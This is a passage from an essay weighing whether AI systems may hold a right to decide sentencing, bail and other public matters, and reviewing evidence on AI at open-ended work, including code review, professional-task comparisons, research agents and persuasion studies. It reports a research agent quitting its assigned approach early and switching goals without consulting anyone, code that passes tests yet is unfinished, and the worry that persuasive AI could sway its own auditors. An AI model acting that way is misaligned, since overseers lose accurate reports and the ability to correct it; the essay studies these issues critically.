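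This is a good answer, but it also weakens the case against algorithms. If written reasons are useful because others can test them, an appeal court could also test a language model's reasons, whether or not they produced the decision. Sanctions aren't clearly a reason to prefer human judges either. Nobody can punish a program, but a minister can dismiss the official who bought it. US federal judges usually hold office for life, and people generally cannot sue them over their rulings, so appeals and public criticism are the main checks on them.

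The accountability argument therefore supports having a person who answers for each decision and can correct it, but that person need not make the decision first. However, human review may offer limited protection. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. A caseworker with 200 files a day and a program that is usually right will probably stop reading closely. Solove and Matsumi also argue that flaws in human decisions don't justify automating them, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be.

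### Government by systems that people cannot follow

Danaher thinks that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy even when people have someone to complain to. In his view, a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and this reliance makes both harder. He uses *algocracy* to mean a system of government in which algorithms organize the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do.

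Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. Books may sit beside kitchen equipment, and workers cannot find anything without directions from the system. They know why the warehouse works this way, but they can no longer follow how it does. Danaher fears the same could happen with public decisions. In his view, taxpayers must not only be told that a program picks out likely tax evaders but also be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every detail of the code.

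Governments could try to use only programs that people can understand. Danaher sees three obstacles: companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine-learning models are often hard to interpret, and each program depends on many others. Even with human review, ordinary citizens would have to trust the few experts who could follow the system, which would replace algocracy (rule by algorithm) with epistocracy (rule by experts).

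He does not conclude that governments should abandon algorithms. He accepts the evidence that they out-predict experts in some fields, and he thinks careful design might make them less biased than officials. On his mixed view of legitimacy, both results and procedures count, so a government may have to give up some understanding and participation for better outcomes, or accept worse outcomes for more understanding and participation.

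His objection does not apply to much of the forecasting record. The Pennsylvania parole formula used three facts, so a prisoner could have worked out his own score in a minute, which he could not have done with an interviewer's impression of him. If people need to understand a procedure, they should prefer the formula. The interview is better for participation, because the prisoner could explain there that he broke a prison rule to get away from a fight.

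*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to the violation of particular duties and rights, and that algorithmic deciders do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant way. The claim about opacity is persuasive, since few drivers feel wronged because they can't explain how a city times its traffic lights. But the claim about duties is less convincing, because the duty to explain a prison sentence belongs to the state, which still has that duty when it uses a program.

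### Authority as a service

Traffic lights also illustrate the best-known theory of how good directions could create authority. Joseph Raz developed it in *The Morality of Freedom*.

1. People already have reasons to act in certain ways, such as to avoid crashing into one another.
2. They sometimes follow those reasons better by obeying someone's directions than by judging for themselves.
3. Those directions then bind them and take the place of their own judgment on the matter.

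Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself, which would rule out giving anyone authority over whom a person marries. Traffic lights at a busy junction meet these conditions. A driver is more likely to avoid a collision by obeying them than by relying on her own judgment, and it makes no difference to her that a program sets the timing.

This does support algorithmic authority, but accuracy studies test whether a program does better than a judge, while Raz's theory depends on whether the people bound by a decision do better by obeying than by deciding for themselves. Even if both the judge and the program met this condition, people would still need to know whose orders to follow when the two conflict. The theory also fits punishment awkwardly, since defendants would not otherwise be sentencing themselves.

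Richard Arneson's view supports premise 5 more directly. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that we should judge political procedures as tools, by their results. He thinks no one has a basic right to power over other people, whether as a king or as a voter. Power should go to the people whose holding it leads to the most just outcomes in the long run.

The best reason to agree with him is that other people suffer from a procedure's mistakes. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison 30 people a year and a program would wrongly imprison 10. Whoever keeps the judges has to justify that choice to the 20 extra people in prison, who may not be much comforted that a human made the mistake.

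Danaher objects that if only results matter, a court could treat witnesses cruelly to get more accurate evidence. He acknowledges the reply that the witnesses' suffering also counts as a result. Arneson's view is more plausible when it counts all results, but it then requires more evidence than an accuracy study supplies, because a program could make better decisions and still produce worse results overall. For example, if every court uses the same program, whoever controls it gains power over all of them. Judges who no longer decide cases may also lose the skill to notice when the program goes wrong.

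### A right to a better machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks whether a person whom the state punishes or denies a benefit has a right to have a human make that decision. He considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to reason about each individual, and harmful effects on society. He concludes that none justifies a general right.

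On accuracy, he points out that American courts don't promise each person a correct decision. They ask whether a process keeps the error rate acceptably low over many cases, and machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. On participation, he notes that most criminal defendants speak through lawyers. He concludes that the right to a lawyer protects a defendant's choice of representative, not personal involvement for its own sake. This conclusion seems hasty, because choosing who will speak for you is a way of taking part, and the choice is pointless unless the decider can respond to what your lawyer says.

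Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. This right would cover due process, privacy and equality as well as forecasts that match the true frequencies. One of his examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. A conscientious official investigated and found the error. A more reliable check would have protected both Taylor and applicants who never met such an official, even though her story seems to show why people need human deciders. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq sees no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to correct.

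Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* adds that individual appeals can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a program grades 1,000 pupils and gets 100 of them wrong. Sixty families appeal, most of them wealthy. The reviewers correct ten mistakes but also raise 25 grades that were right, so 115 pupils now have the wrong grade. The article recommends reviewing the tool's overall performance. That would help next year's pupils, but a girl who loses her university place this year because of a wrong grade needs someone to correct it. The example is a stronger argument for careful appeals than for having none.

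Huq also would not use machines where nothing measurable tracks what the decision is about, or where the decision requires "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". That excludes many reserved decisions. He gives good reasons to doubt that people always have a right to a human decider, but premise 5 makes a stronger claim.

### A jury, a lottery and an arbitrator

An American criminal jury deliberates in private and normally gives no reasons for its verdict, and nobody may punish the jurors for a wrong verdict. If the right to decide always depended on giving reasons and facing sanctions, juries would not have it. Defenders of juries can reply that the judge, the lawyers and the appeal courts provide accountability, while the jury lets ordinary citizens take part. For Arneson, their participation would matter only if it led to more just results.

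Guilt is a question of fact, so accuracy matters more to a verdict than to most reserved decisions. But accuracy doesn't give a right to decide. A witness who knows that the jury has convicted the wrong man can give her evidence to an appeal court, but she has no right to unlock his cell. Similarly, a program that judged guilt more accurately than juries could offer evidence but would have no right to decide the verdict until the law changed, though its record would be a serious reason to change the law.

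A right to decide does not require superior judgment. Suppose a school has 60 places and 200 applicants with equally good claims to them, so it draws names at random. The draw takes no skill, and the losers learn nothing about why they lost. Yet the school may well have a right to decide this way, because the applicants' claims are equal. A computer can run the draw, and few parents would ask for a human instead.

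*When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that an employer who chose between applicants by flipping a coin would cause outrage. The applicants have different qualifications, so the employer would be ignoring reasons it should have considered. People accept a random choice when there is a good reason to choose at random.

In arbitration, the right to decide comes from the parties' agreement. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform, and such systems could make rulings much cheaper and faster. Suppose two building firms agree to let an AI system settle their disputes over invoices. The system has the right to decide because the firms chose it, even if a retired judge would decide better. The firms may sensibly accept a fairly good ruling within a week rather than wait a year for an excellent one.

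Raz used the example of an arbitrator to explain authority. People who refer a dispute to an arbitrator agree to follow the ruling instead of their own opinion, even when they think the ruling is wrong. But their agreement binds only them, and only on the matters they referred. It is also a weaker justification for the arbitrator's authority when one side had no real choice. For example, a shopper who accepts a retailer's terms to buy a camera may not know that the terms include arbitration.

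### Who should flip the coin

Eric Posner ended his lecture on AI judges by saying of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Many people probably share this intuition. Taken literally, it is odd, because a coin has the same odds whoever flips it, and the school lottery suggests that people don't mind a machine making a choice that ought to be random.

People would object to a random decision if the choice ought not to be random. In 1982, Alan Friess, a Manhattan criminal court judge, used a coin toss to decide whether a man would serve 20 days in jail or 30. The state later barred him from judicial office. Having a human in charge did not make the coin toss acceptable, but people knew whom to question and could stop him from doing it again.

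The more persuasive part of Posner's remark is therefore "so we can argue about it". People want someone to be accountable for the claim that a case is a tie. Once they accept that claim, a computer could make the random choice.

Insisting on a human also does the least harm in close cases. If two outcomes are equally good, neither a person nor a program can choose better than a coin flip, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer a program. However, a judge may find a case close only because she has overlooked something, and a program that noticed it would give a better answer.

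### A sentencing system more just than any judge

The hardest test for opponents of premise 5 is a sentencing system stipulated to be more just than any judge. Suppose judges sentence 200 of every 1,000 offenders to six months too long in prison, the system does this to only 50, and the two are otherwise equally good. For every 1,000 offenders, keeping the judges then adds 75 years of undeserved prison, six months for each of 150 people.

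Estlund's point still holds, since the system may not sentence anyone until the law authorizes it. But the legislature could adopt the system after an open debate and publish how it works. A judge could hear each defendant, enter any new facts, explain the result and send apparent mistakes to an appeal court. Defendants could then take part in the decision, understand the main reasons for it and find someone accountable for it. Huq's exclusion of morally charged decisions also seems to no longer apply, because he bases it on what machines can do.

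One remaining objection is that a criminal sentence expresses the community's condemnation, and perhaps only a person can condemn. The philosopher Antony Duff sees punishment as a way of communicating with the offender. On such a view, sentencing is a little like marriage, where the choice has to come from a particular person. A judge who only reads out a program's answer may not be condemning anyone. That would be a real loss, but it is hard to believe that avoiding it justifies 75 years in prison for people who don't deserve them.

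So the stipulated case favours premise 5, at least as advice to the legislature. But the stipulation removes the disagreement that makes real sentencing difficult. Nobody can observe whether a sentence is just, so a real legislature would have to rely on the judgement of people who share the developers' idea of justice. A defendant who rejects that idea could fairly ask why it should govern him.

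### Experiments with robot judges

Public acceptance is easier to measure than a right to decide. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal procedures. In their first experiment, each of 1,710 participants read one story in which a man was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter.

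The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether other people could follow the reasoning. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. When the hearing was before an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story. The table shows how much each change moved the average fairness rating, on a scale from 1 to 7.

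| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Others can follow the reasoning | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People rated the human procedure as fairer, but the gap was modest and was not clearly wider for a prison sentence than for a decision about a camera. Hearings raised fairness ratings about as much for algorithms as for humans. In the second experiment, an algorithm with a hearing and clear reasoning was rated about as fair as a human with neither, which Chen and colleagues call *algorithmic offsetting*. But this compares a good automated procedure with a poor human one. When the procedures were equally good, people still preferred the human.

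The researchers also estimated why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. The feeling that the judge understood John accounted for 12.0%, and the feeling that he had a chance to speak for only 2.0%. If this is right, evidence that algorithms are accurate could make people more willing to accept them. But the estimates depend on strong causal assumptions that the researchers could not test.

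In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach gave 4,250 participants stories about public decisions outside the courts: where refugees should live, who gets a daycare place and who gets into university. The fairness gap appeared again, and people thought decisions were fairer when the reasons were specific enough to the individual.

These ratings do not measure a right to decide. In the first robot-court experiment, a human arbitrator who refused John a refund for a camera got an average rating of about 3.6, while an algorithm that gave him the maximum prison sentence got about 4.4. It would be strange to conclude that an algorithm has a better claim to imprison people than an arbitrator has to rule on a purchase whose terms required arbitration. Participants may have rated the arbitrator lower because they thought the shop had cheated John or that private arbitration is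 unfair.

An unscrupulous government could also raise the ratings by deceiving people. Chen and colleagues worry about long hearings that have no effect on the outcome and soothing explanations that are untrue. People who didn't notice the deception might rate such a court highly. The experiments also used imaginary cases and American participants, and they took place in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT made talking to a computer ordinary.

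Whether people accept a decision procedure still affects its results. *Fair governance with humans and machines* notes that perceptions of fair procedure affect whether people regard government actions as legitimate and whether they comply with the law. If defendants ignored a robot court's orders, its more accurate decisions might do less good than a human court's. Someone who judges procedures by their results has to count this effect, but it wouldn't show whether the defendants were right to object.

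### What it costs to reserve a decision

In 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The city had the right to make that choice, even though the accuracy figures showed how much less effective the search for dangerous pipes would be.

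Accuracy evidence can also give a rough idea of what is lost when a court reserves bail decisions for judges. In the New York simulation, the algorithm jailed 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. At that rate, about 419 of every 1,000 detentions ordered by judges would be unnecessary. At an average of two months each, those 419 detentions add up to roughly 70 years in jail.

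This figure is only a simulated estimate and doesn't give the algorithm a right to decide, but it does indicate how valuable a human decision would have to be to justify the reservation. Defenders of the reservation would also need to explain why the 419 should bear the burden, and whether a hearing before an accountable official could provide most of the same benefits if the algorithm made the forecast.

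There is no comparable figure for sentencing, because researchers cannot count unjust sentences the way they count missed court dates. They would first have to choose between rival ideas of justice. Nobody knows whether reserving sentencing for judges does a great deal of harm or none.

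## What is known about AI on open-ended work

The transfer argument starts from forecasts because, for most of the past century, formulas could produce nothing else. Language models can now draft contracts, write software and run experiments, so researchers can test them on such work directly instead of guessing from parole statistics. Open-ended tasks, like reserved decisions, often have no agreed way to measure the outcome. Success at these tasks would therefore be more relevant evidence than success at predicting grades or missed court dates, provided that someone can tell what counts as success.

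### Four ways to test an open-ended task

Suppose a housing association asks an AI system for a plan to help its older tenants, without saying what "help" means. The association could test the plan in four ways.

- **Automatic scoring.** A program can check that the plan stays within budget and covers every building. It will miss whatever nobody turned into a check, such as whether the tenants would hate the plan.
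- **Blind comparison by experts.** Experienced housing officers can compare the plan with a human adviser's plan without knowing which is which. They can take account of things that nobody listed beforehand, but they are judging a document, and good presentation may hide a weak idea.
- **Acceptance by peers.** The association's managers can decide whether to adopt the plan, as they would with a colleague's. Adoption shows that it satisfied people who could have turned it down. It may also show that they were busy, or that someone argued for it well.
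- **Later results.** The association can wait a year and count falls, complaints and moves into care. These results are closest to what the plan was for, but other things will have changed in the meantime, and someone must still decide how many complaints are worth one fall.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to compare these two standards, because programmers use both automatic tests and human reviewers. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change to the code, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two such projects in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, set up as an *agent* that could run programs and work through many steps by itself.

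The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a solution that had passed. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent had done much of the work, though passing the tests overstates how much.

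That comparison is dated because the model is old, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. In a March 2026 follow-up, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems with automatic tests. The five models dated from 2024 and 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They objected to poor style, damage to other parts of the program and, in some cases, a failure to fix the original problem.

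The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Some of the rejections may reflect standards that had changed since, but METR treats the gap as noise and divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate scores 50%. The finding that half of the passing changes would fail review already includes this adjustment.

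METR concludes that a score from automatic tests overstates how much of the work is finished, not that AI agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The score can also depend on human decisions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published account.

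Measuring later results has also been hard. In a trial in the first half of 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. It began a larger trial that August but reported in February 2026 that the new data were unreliable (METR, 2026). Many developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably underestimates how much time AI saves.

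### Professional work compared blind

OpenAI has used blind comparison on a much wider range of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task would take an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour.

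The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In later results on the same test, the top model reached about 74%. These results are much more direct evidence about professional work than any forecasting study can give, and they suggest that experts now usually like the best models' documents at least as much as a colleague's.

The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Picking between two reports at random would produce agreement half the time, so the experts shared a standard, but only loosely. Some of their disagreement may be noise, and some may come from different views of what makes work good. For example, one lawyer may value a memo that covers every risk and another may value one that a client will read to the end, and the win rate does not show which lawyer is right.

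Presentation also affects the results. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, and that Claude did better overall. The Decoder (2025) reports that PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files made up over 80% of the work, and that models like Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse than people on plain text. Layout matters in this work, because a client can't use a slide with overlapping text. But a judge's reasons for a sentence are mostly plain text, and their quality has little to do with layout.

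GDPval is also only partly open-ended. It leaves the standard of success open but mostly states the goal. Each request gives the full context, and the model answers once and can't ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people often have to work out what a task involves before they can start it, and they found that models did worse when given less context.

Expert graders are expensive, so others have replaced them with AI. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, in which an AI model picks the better of two pieces of work. The company converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, it reset the scale in June 2026 so that human experts' work rates about 1,000. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol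 at 1,748 in July. If that rating is on the new scale, the usual Elo formula implies that the AI grader would pick the model's work over the human expert's about 99% of the time.

A better model could explain part of the jump from 74% to 99%, but so could the change of grader. OpenAI's own automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and OpenAI does not recommend it as a full substitute for them. If AI graders give higher scores to the kind of work that the models they grade tend to produce, the ratings will rise without any improvement that a client would notice.

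### Two research questions and six days

Scientific research is more open-ended than most GDPval tasks, because a researcher may find halfway through that the question was a poor one. Some developers have tested AI on research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where scientists review them without knowing who wrote them. The developers of one system, the AI Scientist-v2, submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, and one passed review in 2025.

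Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why such an acceptance is weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

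Kirgis and colleagues, who include Narayanan, instead gave an agent the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so it could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model differ from the data it was built to handle. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

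The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Eleven of Kirgis's co-authors had answered a question about this beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas also resembled the original authors' ideas.

The reviewers nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents chose their data and experiments badly and drew conclusions the evidence did not support. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it had sought did not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this inference "a huge leap". The other agent had planned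 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

More feedback did not help much. The agents could have their drafts reviewed by another AI, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the results look better, and the agents dropped several attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

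Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both times in one such experiment out of four. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar faults. This makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them, but the evidence still covers only two questions. The original researchers had also spent months on their own answers, with far more computing power, and no human researchers attempted the same questions in six days.

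The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the results. They have published the reviews so that others can check them. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into their first conclusions.

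The reasons for rejection are more informative than the count of two. The agents carried out plans well but were poor at deciding whether a plan was still worth pursuing. The forecasting record shows that formulas are good at combining facts that people have chosen, so it could not have been used to predict whether an agent could tell when to abandon a line of research.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

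AI companies see far more of their own models' research than outsiders do, and their accounts are more optimistic. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", though people still set its priorities. In the same month, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Both companies have a commercial interest in impressing customers and investors.

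The claims may still be true without contradicting what Kirgis and colleagues found. A laboratory can give agents the work that has a clear measure of progress, such as making a program run faster, and keep the rest for its staff. If a quarter of the work is like that, agents could lead all of that quarter without being able to tell a promising question from a dull one. The meaning of 26% also depends on how the company counts, since agents might lead 26 projects out of 100 while a person leads the one that determines what the next model is for.

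Outsiders have little to check such claims against. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three models it covered had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The same month, OpenAI advertised that one of them, Sol, had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. Their own method, which they call a shadow evaluation, would be one way to test the laboratories' claims, if the laboratories let outside experts grade what the agents produce.

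### Goals that the system has to fill in

When people leave part of a goal unstated, whoever does the work has to supply the rest. Suppose a council asks an AI system to improve its bus timetable. The system could try to carry the most passengers, shorten the average wait, or keep the Tuesday bus to a village where nine people have no car. These aims conflict, and the council hasn't said which matters most. Which aim the system pursues will depend partly on decisions its developer made in training it.

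Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call this *implicit value transmission*. They worry that people will treat a model's answer as neutral information and adopt its values without noticing. The contract experiment showed how much those values can differ between models, so a council that chooses a model for its price may also be affecting which transport policy it adopts.

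One remedy is for the model to ask questions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its newest flagship model, claims that the model fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before decisions with serious consequences. If this works as described, the council would hear about the village before the village lost its bus. But the model must first judge which gaps are routine, and a system that mostly counts passengers might treat nine people as too few to ask about.

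A human transport consultant would also fill the gap with her own values, and she might be no more likely to mention the village. The main difference is scale, as with a single rule for every asylum claim. If 200 councils use the same model, one company's training decisions could affect all 200 timetables. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge this isn't inevitable, since people may use different models, give them different instructions or ignore their advice. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and they say researchers don't yet know how often people act on AI advice without checking it.

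Councils can protect themselves by asking the system for several timetables that serve different aims, and a statement of who loses under each. Councillors would then choose between the aims themselves, as the Denver policymakers were asked to do with bullets. This works less well when the gap appears midway through a long task. The research agent that failed to build a detector switched to a different goal, on the stated grounds that the signals it needed did not exist, and nobody was there to ask whether the new goal was still useful. Kirgis and colleagues accept that their instructions were partly responsible, because the instructions required a paper and did not let the agent give up.

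### When approval is the measure of success

Blind comparison and acceptance by peers both measure whether people approve of the work. A decision-maker can win approval by choosing well or by arguing well, and AI systems have become very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

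The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had time to research them. They moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further still. In the fourth experiment, professional canvassers asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

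AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

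Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and donations, not how people grade work, so applying their results to tests of AI is an inference. They raise a related worry, that an AI system with bad aims could sway the people who audit it. Suppose two advisers each make 100 recommendations to a grants committee, and 60 of each adviser's are good. The committee approves 70% of the first adviser's good recommendations and 40% of the bad ones, 58 in all. The second adviser argues better, so the committee approves 85% of the good ones and 65% of the bad ones, 77 in all, and funds 26 bad projects instead of 16. Judged by approvals, the second adviser is far better, although both have equally good judgment.

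Other evidence suggests that the effect may be smaller when experts do the grading. GDPval's graders had the reference files and spent over an hour on each comparison, while the conversations in the persuasion experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. The research agents' writing also failed to persuade reviewers, who criticized the science and complained that the papers were too dense and full of caveats.

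A committee could also reduce the effect by limiting every adviser to the same short report, since AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited how much it could say and how fast. Waiting may also help. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A committee that reviewed its approvals after six months might reverse some that had depended on a persuasive presentation, though it would probably have forgotten some of the good arguments too.

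### Human experts are also judged by their peers

A defender of AI can fairly object that these complaints also apply to people. The work of historians, architects and judges has no single measured outcome either. Their reputations depend on reviews, promotions and colleagues' recommendations, and articulate people do well in all of these. Peer judgment of human work is also noisy, as the NeurIPS committees and METR's maintainers showed. If society trusts an architect because other architects admire her buildings, it seems arbitrary to dismiss the same kind of evidence for an AI system.

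The objection is right that nobody should reject an AI system for lacking a kind of evidence that the people it is compared with also lack. A blind comparison at least has the same imperfect graders judge both. If experts repeatedly prefer the AI system's work in such comparisons, that counts in its favour.

But the graders' mistakes may not affect people and AI systems equally. Reviewers have learned which signs of quality to trust from experience with people. A person who has read the literature thoroughly and run hundreds of careful experiments usually has some idea of which experiments are worth running. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were better at doing thorough work than at judging which experiments were worth running. A reviewer who takes thoroughness as a sign of good judgment may therefore overrate an AI system more than a person, until reviewers have seen enough AI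 work to adjust.

Human experts also build a track record over their careers. If an architect's roofs leak, her clients will find out within a few winters and other people will hear about it. Companies often replace an AI model within months, before anyone knows how its advice turned out, and the new model may behave differently. But researchers can give the same model a hundred old cases in an afternoon and compare its advice with what happened, which would be impractical with an architect. For work with slow but visible results, such as roofs or bus routes, such tests could eventually make up for the short track record.

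It would help much less with sentencing, where the old cases have no agreed right answers. Suppose 12 judges compared sentences without knowing who had written them and preferred a model's to their colleagues'. This would be good evidence that the model meets the profession's standards, as law professors' preference for a model's answers on contract law was. But a panel of crime victims or former prisoners might prefer different sentences.

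## Where laws and scholars draw the line

Legislatures and courts reserve some decisions for people without waiting for evidence on how well AI would make them. They do this because AI may not be good enough yet, or because they think a person should decide even if AI would decide better.

A town might require a licensed driver on every bus because driverless buses crash more often. If driverless buses become safer than those with drivers, the rule loses its purpose. The same town lets only elected councillors pass by-laws, and a program that drafted better ones would not gain the right to pass them. Evidence about accuracy is therefore directly relevant to the bus rule, but it is relevant to the by-law rule only for someone who thinks, like Arneson, that power should go wherever it produces the best results.

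We can find out which reason a rule relies on by asking whether anyone would still want the rule if the AI made no mistakes. Many real rules rely on both reasons.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person or the person explicitly consents. EU or national law can also authorize automated decisions, with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result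 and insist that a human step in.

Article 22 applies equally to a program that wrongly refuses one mortgage in a thousand and one that wrongly refuses one in three. This suggests that the drafters wanted a person to decide even when a program is more accurate, but the exceptions suggest otherwise. If every applicant were owed a human decision, it would be odd to exempt a bank because its contracts require quick answers. In those cases, Article 22 works more like a right of appeal to a human than a rule that reserves the decision for one.

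A company could also try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on each result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in 2023, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

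In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected. EDRi complained that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the member states had dropped the change from their first compromise draft. The states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed on its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides reach a deal.

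### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. The systems the Act classes as high-risk include tools for hiring and dismissing workers, granting public benefits, and helping judges apply the law to the facts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. If a system identifies someone by their face or another physical trait, two people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

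The stated purpose of human oversight in Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That reason would mostly disappear if the risks did. If a benefits program stopped making mistakes that violate people's rights, for example, its overseers would have much less to do. The reason for human control in courts is different. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a human activity, with no condition about error rates.

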